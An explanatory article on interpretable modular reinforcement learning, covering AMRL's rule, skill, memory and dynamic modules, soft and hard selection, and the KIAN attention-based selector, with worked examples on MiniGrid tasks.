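# Interpretable modular reinforcement learning with rules, manuals and retrieval

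## Readable modules and three criteria for judging them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward in the world it acts in, called its environment. In many current systems, a single neural network holds everything the agent has learned. In interpretable modular reinforcement learning, the designer builds the agent partly from pieces that a person can read, such as if-then rules, a game's manual or a database of past cases. Such an agent should learn faster, because it doesn't have to rediscover what people already know, and its decisions should be easier to check. Both expectations are open to dispute, as is how much control the readable pieces should have. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2025) proposes three criteria for comparing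 the forms that such knowledge can take: actionability, interpretability and informativeness.

### Learning from reward

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. That sum is the return. Many researchers, among them Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, let later rewards count for less:

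$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps after time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one.

A standard way to train a neural policy is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built around two alternating phases. The agent acts for a while under its current policy and estimates the advantage $A$ of each action it took, meaning how much better things went than it had expected from that state. It then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and the rest less likely. An adjustment that is too large can ruin the policy, so PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one, takes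 their ratio $\rho$, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action that had probability 0.10 turned out well, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further credit. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 without clipping. The second average is negative because of one task, on which the version without clipping did far worse than random.

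PPO can only learn from rewards the agent receives. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a long chain: find a key, pick it up, carry it to a door, unlock the door, walk to the goal. Until the agent completes the whole chain by chance, every episode returns zero, and nothing in the data shows that picking up the key was useful. The thesis *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this long exploration with how people approach a new task, using recipes, instructions and labels they already understand.

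An experiment with human players gives some idea of the gap. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) asked people to find a green box in a simulated four-room building, with the three movement commands assigned to random number keys. The players worked out the keys during the first episode. Five players with no practice on a simpler version averaged between 0.82 and 0.94 reward over ten episodes. The same researchers trained PPO agents for 200,000 steps on a different task, walking to a named object. This makes the comparison loose, but the players, unlike the agents, already knew what rooms and doorways were. An agent's sample efficiency is how much interaction it needs to reach a given score, and a sample-efficient agent needs little.

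The finished policy is also hard to read. Even the plain PPO network that Wolf and Musolesi train on small grid worlds has 19,384 adjustable numbers, none of which individually stands for anything a person would recognize. Qing and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends a driver on an odd detour. Without a reason, the driver cannot tell whether the system is avoiding a traffic jam or making a mistake.

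### What a module is

Wolf and Musolesi illustrate their alternative with a traffic controller at a junction. The controller uses traffic laws as rules and policies that agents learned at other junctions as ready-made skills. A database holds special cases, which may be too rare to learn by trial and error. One part of the controller still learns from scratch, because the laws, borrowed policies and stored cases will not cover everything that happens at this junction.

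These pieces do not fit together as they stand. A law is a sentence, a policy is a mathematical function, and a past case is a row in a table. What they can have in common is an output. A module, in the sense used from here on, is a store of knowledge $K$ together with a mechanism $M$ that turns it into probabilities over actions in the current state:

$$\pi_M(\cdot \mid s) = M(s \mid K)$$

The probabilities $\pi_M$ are the module's action preferences. For example, a module's knowledge might be the rule that an agent should not step forward when lava lies directly ahead. The mechanism is then a few lines of code that check the tile ahead and, if it holds lava, set the probability of "move forward" to zero and divide the rest among the other actions. When there is no lava, the code must still return probabilities, perhaps equal ones for every action. That choice is part of the mechanism, because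 the rule doesn't specify it. Similarly, two designers can build different modules from the same database of past cases if one copies the action from the most similar case and the other averages over several.

In earlier modular agents, every module was a policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its own reward. The traffic controller instead uses different kinds of modules and combines them with a learned selector. Wolf and Musolesi call this design Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning (AMRL).

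### Actionability, interpretability and informativeness

When a designer can plug in almost any form of knowledge, three criteria help decide which forms are worth using. Actionability is how directly an agent can use a form of knowledge to choose an action. Interpretability is how easily a person can read and check it. Informativeness is how relevant and useful a piece of knowledge is for the task. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "informativeness" differently, to mean the information a human decision-maker gets from a model's output.

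Wolf and Musolesi see a tension between the first two criteria. Trajectories, which are records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took, are easy to act on because an agent in a familiar state can look up what worked there before. But they are harder to obtain, since a competent person or system has to produce them, and they don't explain why the actions were taken. Rules and manuals are easier to obtain and understand but harder to act on. A traffic engineer can read a rule and spot a mistake in it, but an agent can't use the rule until some further process works out whether it applies and what it implies in the current situation.

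They group world models with trajectories. A world model predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as an optional part of an agent, and distinguishes model-based algorithms, which use one, from model-free algorithms, which learn a policy by trial and error alone. World models fit this group less obviously than trajectories do, because an agent can use one to simulate actions before committing to one. But that simulation is also a processing step.

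The table applies the criteria to four forms of knowledge that recur in the research.

| Form of knowledge | Actionability | Interpretability | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | Moderate: code must test each condition and convert the advice into probabilities | High for a short list, lower as the list grows | High where the conditions often hold, none where they never do |
| Manuals | Low: the agent must first connect the words to what it observes | High: ordinary prose, which a person can check against the game | Depends on whether the text covers the situations that decide the task |
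| Trajectory databases | High: each record already pairs a state with an action | Mixed: one record is easy to inspect, thousands are not, and the reasons are missing | High where the present state resembles recorded ones |
| Trained skills | Very high: the skill already returns action probabilities | Low inside the network, though its name and behaviour are open to view | High when the task contains the sub-task the skill was trained for |

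These entries are judgements, and two careful people could grade a manual differently. The criteria are qualitative and Wolf and Musolesi give no scale for them, so "high" means only "higher than in the cells above or below". The row for trained skills is the most open to argument. Wolf and Musolesi count skills, along with rules, as inherently more interpretable than a network trained on the fly, but a skill is usually a neural network too. A person can read the label "unlock the door" and the evidence that the skill does unlock doors, but cannot tell from either what the network will do in front of a door it cannot open.

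Informativeness, unlike the other two criteria, depends on the task as well as the knowledge. The lava rule is equally readable and easy to apply in every task, but it is useless in a room without lava. Wolf and Musolesi gave one agent a skill for unlocking doors, a database of walks across an empty room and a set of rules. They judged all three modules informative for a task with a locked door, two for a bare room and one for a room with lava. A designer therefore has to judge the informativeness of each module again for each new task.

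None of the criteria directly measures whether the knowledge is true, so a database of bad driving is as actionable as one of good driving. Interpretability helps indirectly, because a person who can read a rule may catch an error before the agent acts on it.

### Two tests of understanding

"How readily a person can read and check it" is still vague, and Lipton offers two narrower ideas, simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input, step through the calculation in reasonable time and arrive at its output. It is decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, has its own intuitive explanation. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) apply both ideas to reinforcement learning in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*.

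A model can be decomposable without being simulatable. In a list of five hundred rules, each rule may be perfectly clear while nobody can predict which will fire next, or what happens when four fire together. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point about large collections of simple rules, and Lipton goes further, arguing that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. However, under the definitions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is always decomposable.

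A module can be large and still let a person check individual decisions. Lipton notes that the path from the root of a decision tree to one answer can be short even when the tree is enormous. Similarly, nobody will read a whole database of past cases, but a person can look at the few cases that the agent retrieved for one decision and judge whether they were good precedents. The search procedure is also easy to describe, since the agent finds the most similar case and copies it. The similarity measure can be harder to explain, and if a neural network computes it, much of the opacity returns.

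There is no agreed way to measure these criteria. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. Other studies have measured how far people's estimates are from the true output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept, and makes its own decision trees simulatable by simply capping their depth.

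Most of this work concerns models that make one prediction at a time, and Lipton explicitly sets reinforcement learning aside. An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it faces next. Someone who can predict the next step perfectly may still be unable to predict where the agent will be fifty steps later, so anyone who claims that people can "predict the agent" should specify whether they mean one step ahead or many.

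Soligo and colleagues use "module" in a different sense from the one defined above. They trained ordinary PPO policies with a penalty on long connections between neurons, which moderately reduced return. Separate clusters of neurons emerged, each controlling movement along one axis of a grid. The team works with clusters because single neurons are too numerous and seldom mean anything in isolation. Researchers have to find these modules after training and work out what they do, whereas in a design like the traffic controller, people know what most of the modules contain before training starts.

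### The MiniGrid tasks

Many of the experiments on readable modules use MiniGrid, a set of small two-dimensional worlds. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe each world as a grid of tiles, where a tile is empty or holds an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. Actions have deterministic effects by default. The agent sees only part of the grid, a window of seven by seven tiles, and also receives the direction it is facing and a short text that states its mission. This input is an observation rather than the full state, though papers on modular agents commonly write $s$ for both.

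There are seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) and done. Some actions have no effect in some tasks.

DoorKey is one of the three tasks that matter most here. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page in the official MiniGrid documentation, the task is difficult for standard algorithms because reward is so sparse. Five of the seven actions are useful in this task. Wolf and Musolesi test their agents on 6×6 and 8×8 grids.

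LavaCrossing puts streams of lava between the agent and the goal, each with a single safe gap. According to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page, the S9N1 variant is a nine-by-nine map with one crossing on the way to the goal, and S9N2 has two. Touching lava ends the episode with a reward of zero, and so does running out of time. Before the agent's first success, the reward therefore doesn't show it that lava is worse than wandering about. A rule against stepping into lava gives the agent that information.

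Empty is a bare room with a goal square. The Farama Foundation's *Empty* page recommends the small sizes for checking that an algorithm works at all. In the sixteen-by-sixteen version, the agent starts in the corner opposite the goal, which is too far away to appear in its window, so a rule such as "move towards the goal if you see it" doesn't help with the first part of the route. Only turning and moving forward have any effect in Empty and LavaCrossing, so an untrained agent that picks actions at random wastes four steps in seven on average.

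All three tasks pay the same reward. Failure earns 0, and success earns

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

An agent that reaches the goal with half its time left scores 0.55, and one that arrives at the last moment scores 0.1. Mean reward therefore combines how often an agent succeeds with how quickly it does so. A mean of 0.46 could come from an agent that always succeeds but takes 60 per cent of the allowed time, or from one that scores 0.92 in half its episodes and fails in the others.

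MiniGrid suits readable knowledge because the agent receives each tile in its view as three numbers, which give the object's type, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. A rule can test for "lava directly ahead" by checking one number. A robot with a camera would first need a system that recognizes lava, probably a neural network with errors of its own, and success with rules in MiniGrid does not address that recognition problem.

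Even in these small worlds, designers disagree about what should decide how the knowledge is used. Wolf and Musolesi use a learned selector that weighs the modules against one another in every state. Other designers feed the rules or the manual into the policy network as an extra input, which the network can override. Still others use readable rules to decide, so that a person can follow the decision as well as the knowledge behind it.

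## Combining rules, skills and memory with a learned selector

AMRL leaves each piece of knowledge in its original form and learns only how much weight to give it in each state. A person can still edit the rule list, and a skill trained for one task can be used in the next agent without conversion. Much of AMRL's design is explained by two problems researchers found in the earlier modular agents it builds on, which were made entirely of learned policies. Separately written modules score actions on different scales, and sometimes no module proposes a good action.

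### Several modules, one action

*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a small game in which a rabbit on a five-by-five grid looks for food and avoids a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner has to handle 15,625 states. Splitting the task between a food-finding module that ignores the wolf and a wolf-avoiding module that ignores the food leaves each module with only 625 states. But the rabbit makes one move at a time, so the agent needs a way to choose that move from the two modules' preferences.

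*Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two families of methods for choosing an action when an agent has several modules. In command arbitration, one module fully controls the agent in a given state, while in command fusion the agent combines the modules' proposals.

Modules in this literature usually report Q-values. The Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return that module $i$ predicts, counted in its own reward, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the method that Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed, a central arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values and picks the action with the largest sum:

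$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The following numbers, invented for illustration, show what adding can achieve and how it can go wrong.

| Move | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum if the wolf module's values are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| East | 8 | 8 | 16 | 88 |
| West | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Under command arbitration, the rabbit goes north or west, depending on which module has control. East is nearly as good for both purposes and has the highest sum. Gupta and colleagues call such a move a compromise action and consider the failure to find one the main weakness of command arbitration. The last column shows the weakness of adding. If another programmer wrote the wolf module and used larger rewards, west would have the highest sum, as if the food module did not exist. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten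 in their game, the agent that added Q-values settled at a lower score.

Modules can also combine poorly if each is trained as if it alone will choose the agent's future actions. Russell and Zimdars showed that their agent reaches the best overall policy if every module learns by Sarsa, but not if the modules use Q-learning. Sarsa updates a module's predictions using the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning updates them as if the agent will take the action that the module rates highest, which often doesn't happen when several modules control the same agent. Gupta and colleagues call this an illusion of control. A ready-made skill has the same problem because it was trained as if it would choose every action. For example, it may turn the agent towards a key so that the agent can step forward next, but another module may then turn the agent back.

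Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no method of combining the modules' votes can be ideal, as Simpkins and Isbell recount. They treated the modules as voters and applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. An ideal method would work for any set of modules, pick an action whenever all modules prefer it, compare two actions without regard to a third, ignore the scale of each module's values, and never let one module win every time. With three or more actions, no method has all five properties.

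Simpkins and Isbell give up the last property by adding an arbitrator that always decides. In their algorithm, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator is a reinforcement learner that chooses which module controls the agent. It has its own reward, which in the rabbit game is 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. It learns to give control to the wolf module when the wolf is close and to the food module when the wolf is far away. Since it never uses the modules' Q-values, the tenfold change in reward did not harm its performance. However, a designer must write a reward for the agent as a whole. Simpkins and Isbell also point out that the agent's action always comes from one of the modules, even in a state where none of them would choose the best action.

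Gupta and colleagues combined the two families in GRACIAS. Its arbitrator learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state, and the agent takes the action with the largest weighted sum of Q-values. Equal weights reproduce the plain sum, and a weight of 1 for one module and 0 for the others reproduces Arbi-Q. The arbitrator trains on the overall reward, so it can lower the weight of a module whose values are too large. The system can also use pretrained modules, and it learned faster with them.

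This kind of weighting predates these agents. In a mixture of experts, a neural network design from 1991, a gating network sets how much each specialist network contributes to the output. More recently, Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2026) report in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* that agents that selectively reuse one another's policies have less interference between tasks.

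### Turning knowledge into action preferences

A rule has no reward of its own and therefore no Q-values, so none of these agents could include one. Wolf and Musolesi avoid this problem by having every module output probabilities over actions. This also solves the scale problem, because multiplying a skill's training reward by ten doesn't change its best policy, and every module's probabilities add up to 1.

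However, the conversion to probabilities loses information about how much is at stake, which Q-values show. If the only actions are left, right and forward, a rule against stepping into lava and a rule against walking into a wall both return (0.5, 0.5, 0), although stepping into lava ends the episode and walking into a wall wastes one step. The selector has to learn that difference from reward.

The rule module that Wolf and Musolesi built for MiniGrid contains six rules:

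- If a key is in view, pick it up if possible, and otherwise move towards it.
- If a ball is in view, do the same with the ball.
- If a door is in view, open it if possible, and otherwise move towards it.
- If the goal is in view, move towards it.
- If lava is directly ahead, do not move forward.
- If a wall is directly ahead, do not move forward.

The rules are short, but the code must translate "move towards it" into a turn or a step, depending on where the object is and which way the agent faces. When a rule recommends an action, it assigns that action a probability of 1. The ball rule never applies in DoorKey, LavaCrossing or Empty because these tasks contain no balls.

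Several rules can apply at once, in which case the module averages them. If $R(s)$ is the set of rules whose conditions hold in state $s$, the module returns

$$\pi_{\text{rules}}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{|R(s)|} \sum_{j \in R(s)} \pi_j(a \mid s)$$

An average of probabilities is always a valid set of probabilities. Multiplying the rules' preferences instead would let a single rule veto an action, but two rules that disagreed completely would leave the agent with no action to take. Averaging also has a drawback. In DoorKey, an agent without the key may see the key on its left and the locked door on its right. The key rule recommends turning left, the door rule recommends turning right, and the module gives each turn a probability of one half. The agent needs to fetch the key first, but the six rules don't include that order.

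The skill module is simpler. Its knowledge is a pretrained policy, and its mechanism runs that policy on the current observation. Wolf and Musolesi use a skill from the MiniGrid task Unlock, where the agent must open a locked door. In DoorKey, this skill handles the key and the door but was never trained to walk on to the goal. The third module is the agent's memory, a database of past cases.

None of these modules changes during training, so on their own they would have the same limitation as Arbi-Q. If every module gives the right action a probability of zero, no weighting can raise it. Wolf and Musolesi therefore add a dynamic module, a neural policy that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reward for the whole task. Its output layer gives every action a probability above zero. As long as the selector gives this module some weight, the agent can try any action, even one that all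 the other modules rule out.

### Soft selection and the lava example

The selector is a small neural network that takes in the current state and returns one weight per module. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With soft selection, the agent's policy is the weighted sum of all the modules' preferences. Writing $w_M(s)$ for the weight of module $M$, this is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w_{\text{dyn}}(s)\, \pi^{\theta}_{\text{dyn}}(a \mid s) + \sum_{M \neq \text{dyn}} w_M(s)\, \pi_M(a \mid s)$$

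Here $\theta$ denotes the trainable parameters of the dynamic module. The weights depend on the selector's own parameters, $\phi$. At every step the agent runs all the modules, weights their outputs, samples an action from the result and observes the reward. After collecting a batch of experience, it uses PPO to update $\phi$ and $\theta$.

Suppose an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Lava is directly ahead, and the goal is straight ahead beyond it. The numbers in this example are invented. The goal rule applies and returns (0, 0, 1), since the goal is forward. The lava rule also applies and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). No other rule applies, so the rule module returns the average of the two. This example omits the memory module to keep the calculation short.

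| | Weight | Left | Right | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule module | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Skill module | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Dynamic module | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agent's policy | | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.43 |

The probability of moving forward into the lava is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.43$. This is the most likely action, even though the agent has a correct rule against it and gives the rule module the most weight.

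Two averages weaken the lava rule. Inside the rule module, the goal rule cancels half of its effect. Outside it, the skill and the dynamic module add probability to the forbidden step. Rules in AMRL normally only influence the choice of action, but Wolf and Musolesi offer an optional mask for cases like this that lets trusted rules forbid actions outright.

The example also shows the best argument for keeping rules outside the network, which is that people can change them without retraining the agent. Suppose an engineer notices the conflict and rewrites the goal rule so that it does not apply when lava is in the way. The rule module now returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the probability of moving forward immediately drops from 0.43 to 0.18. If the same advice were stored in the policy's parameters, the engineer would have no rule to edit. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth argue more generally that retraining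 is costly, hard to audit and poorly suited to changes such as a revised safety rule. They propose that the agent instead consult a specification that people can read and edit, with separate entries for when an action is possible, what is forbidden and what is preferred.

In AMRL, the selector's weights limit how much an edit to the rules can change the agent's behavior. The selector receives the state but not the modules' proposals, so it keeps giving the rule module a weight of 0.5 whether the edit improves the rules or makes them worse. It learned that weight from experience with the old rules, and only further training will change it.

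Soft selection also finds compromise actions less reliably than a sum of Q-values does. In the rabbit game, if the food module always goes north and the wolf module always goes west, their mixture never picks the compromise, east. East can only come out ahead if the modules give some probability to their second choices. For example, suppose the food module gives north, east and west probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and the wolf module gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. Equal weights then give east 0.45 and the other two moves 0.275 each. Training tends to push a policy towards one action per state, so a thoroughly trained skill is likely to give little probability to the second choices that a compromise needs.

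### How the selector learns from fixed modules

Neural networks learn by differentiation, calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the result. The derivation in Wolf and Musolesi shows why they can still be combined with if-then rules and database searches, whose outputs jump from one value to another or come from code that can't be differentiated.

It starts from the policy gradient, a standard formula for how the expected return $J$ changes with a policy's parameters:

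$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

For each action the agent took, moving the parameters along $\nabla \log \pi$ makes that action more likely. The update goes in this direction if the advantage $A$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, we only need to differentiate the weighted sum.

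Take the dynamic module first. Its parameters $\theta$ appear in one term of the sum, and the derivative of everything else is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{w_{\text{dyn}}(s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi^{\theta}_{\text{dyn}}(a \mid s)$$

The selector's parameters $\phi$ appear only in the weights:

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid s)} \sum_{M} \pi_M(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\phi\, w_M(s)$$

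The second formula sums over all the modules. For each module, it multiplies the derivative of the module's weight by $\pi_M(a \mid s)$, the probability the module gave to the action taken. The formula doesn't use the derivative of $\pi_M$ itself, so training requires only the module's output, and a module can be a list of rules, a search through a table or a frozen neural network. Wolf and Musolesi derive these formulas for the plain policy gradient and take them as justification for training with PPO.

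The selector's formula becomes easier to interpret if one writes out how it produces its weights. The network gives each module a score $z_M$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Differentiating with respect to one score gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial z_M} = \frac{w_M(s)\, \pi_M(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - w_M(s)$$

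The fraction is the share of the action's probability that came from module $M$. If this share is larger than the module's weight, the module gave the action a higher probability than the agent as a whole did. In that case, the module's score rises when the action turns out well and falls when it turns out badly. The values for the step forward in the lava example are as follows.

| Module | Weight | Share of the 0.43 | Share minus weight |
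|---|---|---|---|
| Rule module | 0.5 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Skill module | 0.2 | 0.28 | +0.08 |
| Dynamic module | 0.3 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

Suppose the agent steps into the lava. If it has reached the goal often enough to expect some reward, the advantage is negative. The scores of the rule and skill modules fall, and the dynamic module's score rises. This is partly reasonable, since the dynamic module favoured the step least. But the selector has only one weight for the whole rule module, so the correct lava rule loses influence because of the bad goal rule. A designer could make each rule a separate module, but the selector would then have more weights to learn.

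The dynamic module's formula multiplies the usual learning signal for an action by the module's share of that action's probability. This share is 14 per cent for the step forward and $0.12 / 0.285$, or 42 per cent, for a left turn, which the dynamic module favoured. A dynamic module with very little weight therefore learns very slowly, and while it stays bad, training does not push the selector to raise its weight. Useful supplied knowledge could thus hold back the only part of the agent that can go beyond it. The danger is less severe where the supplied modules are plainly useless, because training then pushes the selector to shift weight towards the dynamic module. In DoorKey, the weight moved from the Unlock skill to the dynamic module once the door was open.

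The selector adds little to the size of the network. Wolf and Musolesi describe it as having two layers, 64 units wide, and using the same image-processing layers as the dynamic module. Their AMRL agent has 19,644 trainable parameters, only 260 more than plain PPO. A single layer that turns 64 values into four weights needs exactly 260, which suggests that the selector and the dynamic module also share their hidden layer. Because the agent has to run the modules, it takes about 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action, over four times as long as plain PPO.

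One of the older arguments for modularity is that it leaves less to learn. Simpkins and Isbell explain that in a table-based learner such as Arbi-Q, choosing between two modules instead of four actions halves the number of table entries to learn. This argument does not apply to AMRL, which trains a selector as well as a complete policy in its dynamic module, and so has slightly more to learn than PPO. Any gain in learning speed has to come from better experience. For example, if a skill module makes the right actions likely, the agent opens the door early and finds out sooner what lies behind it.

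### Why hard selection learns poorly

AMRL can also use hard selection, which randomly picks one module to control the agent at each step. The selector's weights are the probabilities of picking each module. This is command arbitration again, so every action comes from one identifiable module, and in principle only that module has to run. But hard selection performed much worse than soft selection. On the larger DoorKey grid, it made almost no progress in the time soft selection took to solve the task.

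Wolf and Musolesi attribute this to hard selection's inability to combine preferences from several modules, and add that the result depends on a temperature setting. The first explanation cannot be complete. If the weights are the same, drawing a module and then drawing an action from it gives each action the same probability as soft selection. In the lava example, the agent draws the rule module half the time and then moves forward half the time. Adding the corresponding probabilities for the other modules again gives 0.43. Since the agent draws a new module at every step, whole episodes are also equally likely under both methods. The two agents must therefore differ in how they learn their weights.

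A random draw is an awkward thing to learn through. The selected module is either number one or number two, and a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to which of them comes up, so there is no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. The agent generates a random number $g_i$ for each module from a particular bell-like, lopsided distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of the module's weight. Picking the module with the largest total is equivalent to drawing a module according to the weights. The trick is to use softmax in place of the largest total:

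$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log w_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log w_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close $y$ comes to a clear-cut choice. The weights in the lava example are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the random numbers are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the totals are −0.49, −0.11 and −1.10, so the skill module has the largest total despite having the smallest weight.

| Temperature | Rule module | Skill module | Dynamic module |
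|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the skill module takes practically everything. At 3, the values are close to an even split.

Wolf and Musolesi tested different temperatures on the 6×6 DoorKey grid, using ten independent training runs of 100,000 frames, each with a different random seed. In the version they also used for their main experiments, the agent rounds $y$ to a clear-cut choice when it acts and uses the smooth values only to compute derivatives. In the other version, it acts on the smooth values directly. Temperatures around 3 worked best in both versions, and performance fell as the temperature approached zero.

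The version with rounding shows the effect of temperature on learning more clearly. Exactly one module acts at each step whatever the temperature, so a higher temperature cannot help by blending the modules' advice and can only change the learning signal. That signal is erratic at low temperatures. The derivative of a module's value $y_i$ with respect to its own total is $y_i(1-y_i)/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.1, this can reach 2.5 when two modules are nearly tied, and it shrinks towards zero when one module wins clearly. At a temperature of 3, it is never more than 0.083. The signal is steadier at high temperatures but has a different error, because the derivatives describe a mixture of modules while the agent acted on only one.

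Selecting modules at random may also distort the probability ratio in PPO. If the agent draws fresh random numbers when it recalculates the probability of a past action, it may select a different module. For example, if a step forward had a probability of 0.5 under the rule module and now has a probability of 0.2 under the dynamic module, the ratio is 0.4, far below the clipping limit of 0.8, although no parameter has changed.

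Soft selection avoids these difficulties because its formula includes the probability that each module gave to the action. One step forward therefore provides information about all three weights, including those of modules that a single draw would have skipped. Hard selection gets a noisier version of this information, so it needs more experience to learn the same weights. It did solve the 6×6 grid in one experiment with 200,000 frames, twice the length of the temperature test. In the version that acts on smooth values, hard selection works best at a temperature of 3, where it becomes a weighted average with added noise and most resembles soft selection.

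## Weighting modules by attention, and adding new ones later

AMRL's selector returns one weight per module, so the number of modules fixes its output size. Wolf and Musolesi list this as a limitation of their design, though they expect agents to have few modules in practice. Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues (2015) introduced A2T, an earlier selector for trained policies, in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer*. Its network takes in the state and returns one score for each supplied policy, plus one for a policy that learns from scratch. Neither network has an output for a module added after training.

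In *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2023) proposed the Knowledge-Inclusive Attention Network (KIAN), a selector that should accept new or replacement modules without retraining.

### Keys and a query

KIAN has an inner actor, which is a neural policy that learns from scratch and does the same job as AMRL's dynamic module. The supplied modules can be if-else programs, lookup tables or trained networks. KIAN differs in how it calculates the weights. Each module has a key $k_M$, a short list of learned numbers that stays the same in every state. A small network called the query takes in the state and returns a list $\Phi(s)$ of the same length. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, such as MiniGrid, the module's score $z_M$ measures how well the two lists match:

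$$z_M = \frac{\Phi(s)\cdot k_M}{\lVert\Phi(s)\rVert\,\lVert k_M\rVert} $$

$z_M$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As in AMRL, softmax turns the scores into weights. Chiu and colleagues use keys of eight numbers in MiniGrid. The invented example below uses keys of two numbers, in a state where the query returns (0.6, 0.8).

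| Module | Key | Match | Weight | Weight after adding "avoid lava" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Avoid balls | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Inner actor | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Avoid lava | (0, 1) | 0.8 | | 0.31 |

A new module needs a key. Here the designer copies the key of "avoid balls", as Chiu and colleagues did in one of their experiments. The query doesn't change, and the first two modules keep the same weights relative to each other. But the two avoidance modules together now have 61 per cent of the weight, where one had 44 per cent before, and the inner actor's share has fallen by almost a third. The agent can use the new module immediately, but its behaviour changes in ways that nobody has trained or tested.

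KIAN's selector is also more similar to AMRL's than it looks. For each module, the last layer of AMRL's selector stores 64 numbers, multiplies them by the 64 values from the layer below and adds a constant. In effect, the stored numbers are a key and the values from the layer below are a query. A programmer could add 64 numbers and a constant for a new module and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Chiu and colleagues argue that changing the number of policies in A2T requires significant retraining of the whole network, but that is only true if the programmer rebuilds the network from scratch. KIAN does make the change more convenient, since a new module adds 8 numbers instead of 65.

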